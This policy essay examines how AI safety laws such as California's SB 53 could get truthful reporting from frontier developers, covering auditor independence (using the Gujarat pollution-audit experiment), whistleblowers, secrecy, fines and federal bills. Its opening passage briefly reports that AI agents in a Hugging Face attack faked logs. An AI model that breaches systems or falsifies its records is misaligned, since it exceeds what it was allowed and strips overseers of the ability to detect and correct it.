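The short incident reports that the state laws require won't answer most of an investigator's questions. Arnold and Llerena list many questions that such reports would leave open about the Hugging Face attack, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Officials can't anticipate every question when they write a form, so they need the power to demand more information afterwards. The EU's AI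 Office has this power and used it within weeks. Staff stationed at the developers, like the NRC's resident inspectors, could also read the records without waiting for a report.

Access doesn't help much if officials can't interpret what they find. Arnold and Llerena say that states will often lack the resources and expertise to handle national security questions, and they want states to share more of what they learn with the federal government. The records may also be wrong. Agents faked logs in the Hugging Face attack, so developers would need to store logs where the models can't alter them.

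### The Gujarat experiment

Private auditors could supply some of the expertise that states lack, but they need a reason to report what they find. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how to give auditors such a reason.

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

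The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this kind of private audit. They randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
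3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that this might happen.
4. In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

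The new system made such false readings about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator had a record of acting on violations, having disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cut the most had started far above those limits.

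The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so they could not measure the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that tying pay to accuracy mattered too. The new system made audits more truthful, though some false reporting continued, but it did not get more plants to submit audits. Around 30% of plants in both groups submitted none in a given year, some because the rule didn't apply to them.

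### Who would choose and pay AI auditors

The Illinois General Assembly let developers choose their own auditors, so its system is closer to Gujarat's old one than to the one tested in the experiment.

| | Gujarat's old system | The experiment | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
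| Does pay depend on the findings? | Plants could arrange this | Only on their accuracy, in the second year | The law forbids it |
| Does anyone repeat the work? | Very little oversight | Engineers repeat 20% of readings | The law doesn't require it |
| How long can an auditor stay? | Three years in a row | New assignments each year | No limit |

Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. An auditor who reveals that the company hid the score of 62 could lose one of a handful of possible clients. Brundage and colleagues describe similar pressure on today's assessors, who examine models by invitation and need developers' cooperation to see the next one. They recommend standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and a body like the PCAOB to oversee them. They also list other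 sources of payment, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but don't recommend one because there is so little evidence.

Gujarat provides some of that evidence, and Illinois could apply it with few new mechanisms. The state already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. It could collect audit fees in the same way, assign the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating a test might be easier than in Gujarat, because a developer can save the exact version of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. A second team would find it harder to check a judgment about whether a developer's safeguards were good enough.

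The biggest obstacle is the shortage of auditors. Gujarat's experiment had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. Many of their organisations specialise, so random assignment could send experts in biological weapons to judge a hacking test. A state might have to assemble teams from several organisations. Business groups in California have called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", and the state dropped an annual audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

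Recent laws and proposals address parts of the problem. A California law summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and bars them from auditing a company if their ties to it could impair their independence. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final version restricts such moves only during the audit. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, who would be largely free to publish their concerns. A draft bill in Congress that month would have required audits twice a year by licensed auditors, though developers would still have hired the auditors.

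An independent auditor can also be deceived. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. They recommend that the leading developers aim for the second-lowest level, at which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. A company could still hide the 62 from such an audit, but it would be harder.

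### Insiders who can report safely

An employee who saw the score could report it without waiting for an audit. Insiders have exposed failures in disclosure systems before. Two EPA scientists, for example, described how chemical reports disappeared inside the agency.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects all employees who report a violation of the law, but it protects only "covered employees" when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that these are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

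| Who reports | A violation of SB 53 | A catastrophic risk without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the team that tests for dangerous capabilities | Protected | Probably protected |
| An engineer who trains models to write code | Protected | Unclear |
| A recruiter who hears about the result at lunch | Protected | Probably not protected |
| An engineer in London with a British contract | Not protected | Not protected |

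The last row follows from the law's place in California's labour code, which applies only to people employed under California law. The second column of protections matters most here, because a developer can keep a dangerous capability secret for months without violating SB 53. The engineer who trains the model might be the first to notice the danger and still not know whether the law protects them if they report it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to the bill for narrowing the group of people protected and weakening other safeguards.

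The chemical rule's boundary seems better because it includes the knowledge of any employee who can understand its significance. An AI law could start the reporting deadline when such an employee learns of the danger, and could protect those same employees.

Protecting more employees would probably bring more mistaken reports, and developers would worry about leaks. SB 53 already limits both problems by requiring covered employees to have reasonable cause and to report to officials or certain colleagues. A state with access to test records could also quickly check whether a claim was true. Wider protection would still exclude people the developer doesn't employ, including the auditor's staff, though AB 1405 forbids registered auditors from retaliating against their own whistleblowers.

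### What to keep confidential

A full report on the hacking test could be dangerous to publish because it might describe unfixed security flaws or reveal training methods that a rival could copy. The state laws deal with this by keeping whole incident reports and internal-use summaries out of public records. California and Illinois also limit reports on internal use to officials with a specific need to know.

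A law could instead divide the information among three groups.

| Who would see it | What they would see |
|---|---|
| The public, after a delay | The developer's name, the date and the type of dangerous capability |
| State officials | The score, how the developer tested the model, its safeguards and any internal use |
| Approved specialists, on the developer's premises | The attack methods and technical details of the model |

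Secrecy limits scrutiny even when officials receive everything. According to Arnold and Llerena, employees of OpenAI and its competitors, academics and sceptics all raised useful questions in public after the Hugging Face attack. Most people with the relevant expertise work outside government, so a confidential report would reach few of them. Publication also lets outsiders notice what officials have missed, as journalists did with DuPont's reports on GenX.

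Companies may also label too much as secret, as the thousands of trade secret claims made by drug manufacturers in Oregon suggest. An auditor who has read the full text can tell the public whether the redactions are justified. METR has done this for one developer's safety document, and Anthropic's proposal would make it a regular part of an evaluator's job.

Rivals and thieves could learn from even a brief public notice that a company has a model worth copying. Delaying the notice by a few months would reduce that risk, especially if the company had released the model by then. Officials could extend the delay if the model was still secret, but they should have to give a reason each time, because otherwise a temporary exception could become permanent.

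## Penalties and enforcers that would last

An auditor might find the hacking score of 62 that a developer left out of its reports. Whether the developer takes that risk depends partly on the fine. The California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025), which contains SB 53's penalties, bases the fine on the severity of the violation, caps it at $1 million, and allows only the attorney general to seek it.

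### What silence costs under SB 53

A company must have more than $500 million in annual revenue to count as a large developer under SB 53. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. If the state detects one hidden incident in ten, the expected fine for hiding one is at most $100,000.

Suppose reporting an incident would delay a product and cost the company $5 million. If hiding the incident carried a one-in-ten chance of a fine, the fine alone would deter the company only if it exceeded $50 million. The state might count several violations, since a company that hides an incident may also break its own framework and mislead the public. But three violations at $1 million each would raise the expected fine only to $300,000. A well-known developer probably has more to fear from bad publicity and from lawsuits under other laws.

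The EU ties its maximum fine to revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would have set fines by the day, at up to $1 million per violation, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The table shows the maximum fine for hiding one reportable incident for 100 days, with revenue in each law's currency.

| Law | Company with 500 million in revenue | Company with 20 billion in revenue | Expected fine for the larger company at 10% detection |
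|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| EU AI Act | €15 million | €600 million | €60 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | $100 million | $100 million | $10 million |

A fixed cap also weakens over time even if no one changes it. If a developer grows from $500 million to $20 billion in revenue, SB 53's maximum penalty falls from 0.2% of the developer's revenue to 0.005%. With 3% inflation, the cap loses about a quarter of its value in ten years. Setting the cap as a percentage of revenue avoids both problems.

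Daily fines have a different advantage in that they keep growing until the company discloses. But they deter delay only if they start at the deadline, whereas under the clinical trials law they start only after a formal notice. Officials can also settle for much less than the maximum, as the EPA did with DuPont.

### More than one enforcer

An attorney general with other priorities can reduce SB 53's expected fine to zero by not enforcing the law, without announcing that decision. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' reports and seek the same penalties as the federal attorney general. If five offices each had a 30% chance of pursuing a breach and decided independently, the chance that at least one would pursue it would be about 83%. The true figure would be lower because real offices would see the same evidence and face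 similar politics, but one change of government could not quietly end enforcement everywhere.

The best mode duty had enforcers outside government, because competitors sued by patent owners had a motive to look for breaches. A rival AI company has a similar motive but would rarely know that an incident had happened inside another company. A victim such as Hugging Face at least knows about the attack on its own systems.

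*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A victim who sued could use discovery to find out what the developer knew and when, and might find incidents the developer never reported. Liability would do little about a model that misbehaves only on its developer's own servers, because there would be no outside victim to sue.

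The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one policy blueprint, argues that liability for severe harms would attach consequences to the blueprint's other obligations. But the blueprint stated liability only as a principle and gave courts no workable standard to apply.

Insiders could report incidents that have no victim, but effective rewards for them depend on large fines. The SEC pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million. The same percentages of SB 53's maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk a career. Ten percent of a €600 million fine would be €60 million.

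Informants also need protection from retaliation. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a federal bill of that name could leave out contractors who test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI law.

An agency can't end a private right to sue on its own, because the legislature has to repeal it or a court has to narrow it. Officials can more easily weaken a programme that rewards tips, by delaying action on them or taking years to pay. A law would therefore need to reserve part of each fine for rewards and set a deadline for officials to act on tips and pay.

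### Conditions on release

Before 2011, an inventor who hid the best mode of carrying out an invention could lose the patent. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to the patent would be permission to release a model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

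If a new model would bring in $10 million a day and the agency won't approve it until the developer hands over a missing test result, a 30-day wait costs the developer $300 million. The agency doesn't have to win a lawsuit first. Under a law without this condition, a company with a bad audit may face publicity and penalties, but "the release ships anyway", as *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* says of an earlier federal draft.

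An agency can make an approval requirement meaningless by approving everything. An AI regulator with too few staff could start assuming that every developer complies, as patent examiners do with the best mode requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology says that a release requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the responsible agency can keep up with the models. It adds that, with only about five frontier labs, having the government test models could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

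Legislators should also decide what happens if the agency doesn't answer. If a model counts as approved after 30 days of silence, a later government could end the requirement in practice by cutting the agency's staff. If silence means refusal, the same cuts would hold up every release, and companies would press for more staff or for repeal.

A condition on release also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal use and release. The July FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend internal use, but only after finding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Final orders would have expired after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. This power could stop a dangerous model but would not punish a company for leaving something out of its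 reports.

A narrower condition might last longer. A law could block release only until the developer had filed every required report and an auditor had signed them. Officials would need fewer staff to check this than to decide whether a model was safe, and outsiders could see whether officials had skipped the check. But a dangerous model with complete paperwork would pass.

### Keeping the agency at work

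An enforcer created by executive order is easy to dissolve. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created that way in 2022, investigated major hacks. In January 2025 the government dissolved it by memo while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon attacks on telephone companies (Canary Institute, *Congress moves at tech pace*, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is established by statute and has lasted about sixty years.

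Current federal oversight of AI has the same weakness. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. Congress has passed no frontier AI law to back that deadline, so a later White House could drop it without a vote in Congress.

A statute doesn't guarantee that an agency will act either. The table lists some features that could help and how each might fail without a public decision to end it.

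| Feature | How it could quietly stop working | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Power to update triggers by rule | The agency uses it to exempt companies | Let the agency widen the duty but leave narrowing to the legislature |
| Money and staff for enforcement | Legislators don't provide the money, or managers move the staff | Fees from developers that only the enforcement office may spend |
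| Deadlines for the agency | The agency misses them | A default rule that takes effect if it does |
| A public list of late filers | Nobody updates it | Automatic publication on the due date |

The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law only asks another department for recommendations. The July FRONTIER Act would have let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Canary would reverse this, which makes sense because raising a threshold can only release companies from the duty. Courts can still strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute, so the most important triggers should be in the statute itself.

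Funding is harder to protect. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, that authorised $100 million a year for the responsible federal centre from 2027 to 2029. It also allowed the centre to charge fees and to pay experts more than the normal federal scale. But Congress has to appropriate authorised money separately before the centre can spend it. Canary found no money in the July FRONTIER Act. Fees are safer, though the SEC has cut the budget of the PCAOB, which is funded by fees.

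Agencies' deadlines for writing rules also need consequences. The July FRONTIER Act gave the Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for frameworks. The Department of Health and Human Services missed its deadline for the clinical trials rule by almost six years. A court can order an agency to issue an overdue rule, but courts usually let the agency decide whom to punish.

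A law could get around that discretion with an automatic late fee. A developer that missed a quarterly summary would owe perhaps $100,000 a day from the due date, without a warning letter, unless the agency published a reason for waiving the fee. The company would therefore owe the money even if the agency did nothing. A public list could show which developers had filed on time without revealing the contents of their filings. Neither measure would work for incident reports, because outsiders don't know when one is due.

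### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compared the three main federal proposals on December 4, 2026. None had become law.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced on December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who tests or assesses the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
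| Power over releases | Government may block dangerous models | Approval needed before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The last row is a major change. The original FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its summary listed the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it was meant to displace. Canary pointed out that if a court had struck down the federal transparency duties, perhaps on free-speech grounds, the ban on state rules might have survived alone. The Great American AI Act carried another risk, because its transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years, according to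 DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The July FRONTIER Act had a better trigger for reporting than the state laws. It counted loss of control and the theft of weights as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt, and gave developers 72 hours to report them. The Hugging Face attack would very probably have qualified. But Canary notes that the bill did not give the new Under Secretary power to subpoena documents or otherwise investigate, and did not protect employees who reported. The Commerce Secretary could also dismiss the Under Secretary at will.

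The SAFE AI draft would grant the most extensive powers. Its sponsors promised civil penalties and described the bill as a floor for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill could even let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. But apart from the emergency powers, most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of the duties would begin in September 2028.

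Congress looks unlikely to pass a bill in that form soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The SAFE AI draft has one Republican sponsor, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

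### The risk of tactical lawsuits

Private enforcement could bring back the kind of tactical litigation that discredited the best mode requirement. Patent law's false marking rule is an even clearer warning. It used to let anyone sue a company that falsely marked a product as patented, and keep half the fine. In 2009 the Federal Circuit ruled that the fine of up to $500 applied to each article, so the fine for a run of plastic lids could in theory reach billions of dollars. Hundreds of suits followed, many over patents that had merely expired. In 2011 Congress ended most of these suits, including those already in court, in the same act that removed the best mode penalty.

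An AI law could avoid some of this by limiting private suits to people harmed by an incident, and by basing those suits on logged events instead of anyone's state of mind. Fines proportional to the harm would also give plaintiffs less to gain from technical slips. The law could also let the government dismiss weak suits, as it can when private citizens sue over fraud against federal programmes, but this would give officials back some of the power to stop enforcement. Under any design, a rival could still use discovery to look for secrets, though judges can restrict who sees them.

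### Defensive reporting

Large penalties can also lead companies to file more reports than a regulator can use. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's FinCEN bureau. A bank can face heavy fines for missing a report but faces little penalty for filing a useless one. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) uses an economic model to show how higher fines can make such reports less informative, because banks report so much that investigators can't tell which cases matter.

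The same could happen with AI. Suppose a report costs $5,000 to prepare, and a developer sees a one-in-1,000 chance that the state will fine it for leaving out a trivial event. With a $1 million fine, the expected cost of not reporting is $1,000, so the developer doesn't report. With a $100 million fine, the expected cost is $100,000, so it reports the event just in case.

Evidence on whether the bank reports are useful is mixed. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, a median of about 4% of reports led to follow-up from law enforcement. This figure probably understates the reports' value, because investigators can search the database without telling the bank. In a 2020 GAO survey, about 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used bank reports, including those on large cash transactions, in investigations over the previous few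 years.

There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, so a regulator probably won't receive millions of reports. But the EPA fell behind with only about 550 chemical reports a year, so even a few hundred can be too many for a small staff. The best remedy is to reserve the largest fines for deliberate concealment and treat honest mistakes about borderline events leniently. SB 53 already bases the fine on the severity of the violation, and that rule could stay in place with a much higher cap.

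### Costs that favour large companies

Compliance costs can protect the largest companies. A $5 million annual audit would take 1% of revenue at a company that brings in $500 million a year, but only 0.025% at one that brings in $20 billion. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. That support fits the suspicion that big developers can live with rules that burden their rivals.

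The July bill partly addressed this objection with three tiers. Continuous outside assessment would have applied only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, roughly five companies by Canary's estimate. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period would still have needed an annual audit, while smaller frontier developers would have had to file only reports on their models and incidents. Fines based on revenue also burden small companies less than fixed fines do. But tiers give companies a reason to stay just below a threshold, and a small company can still train a dangerous model.

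Large developers don't always favour strict rules either. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says a leaked draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. An established company may benefit from either a light national law or a heavy one, so its support for a bill is poor evidence of whether the bill would work.

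### Light duties as a first step

Some supporters of SB 53 defend its light duties as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. The Carnegie Endowment says governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The past year gives this defense some support, since lawmakers are now considering much stronger federal bills and OpenAI itself has asked California to extend SB 53 to unreleased models.

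But most of what changed their minds did not come from SB 53. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, and state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. A weak law can also use up political attention. Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft could forestall stronger regulation.

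The learning argument is a good reason to go slowly on rules about how developers build and test models, because nobody yet knows which of those rules work, but it does little to justify small penalties or a single enforcer. If companies risk little by ignoring a reporting duty, officials may receive few reports and conclude that there are few incidents.
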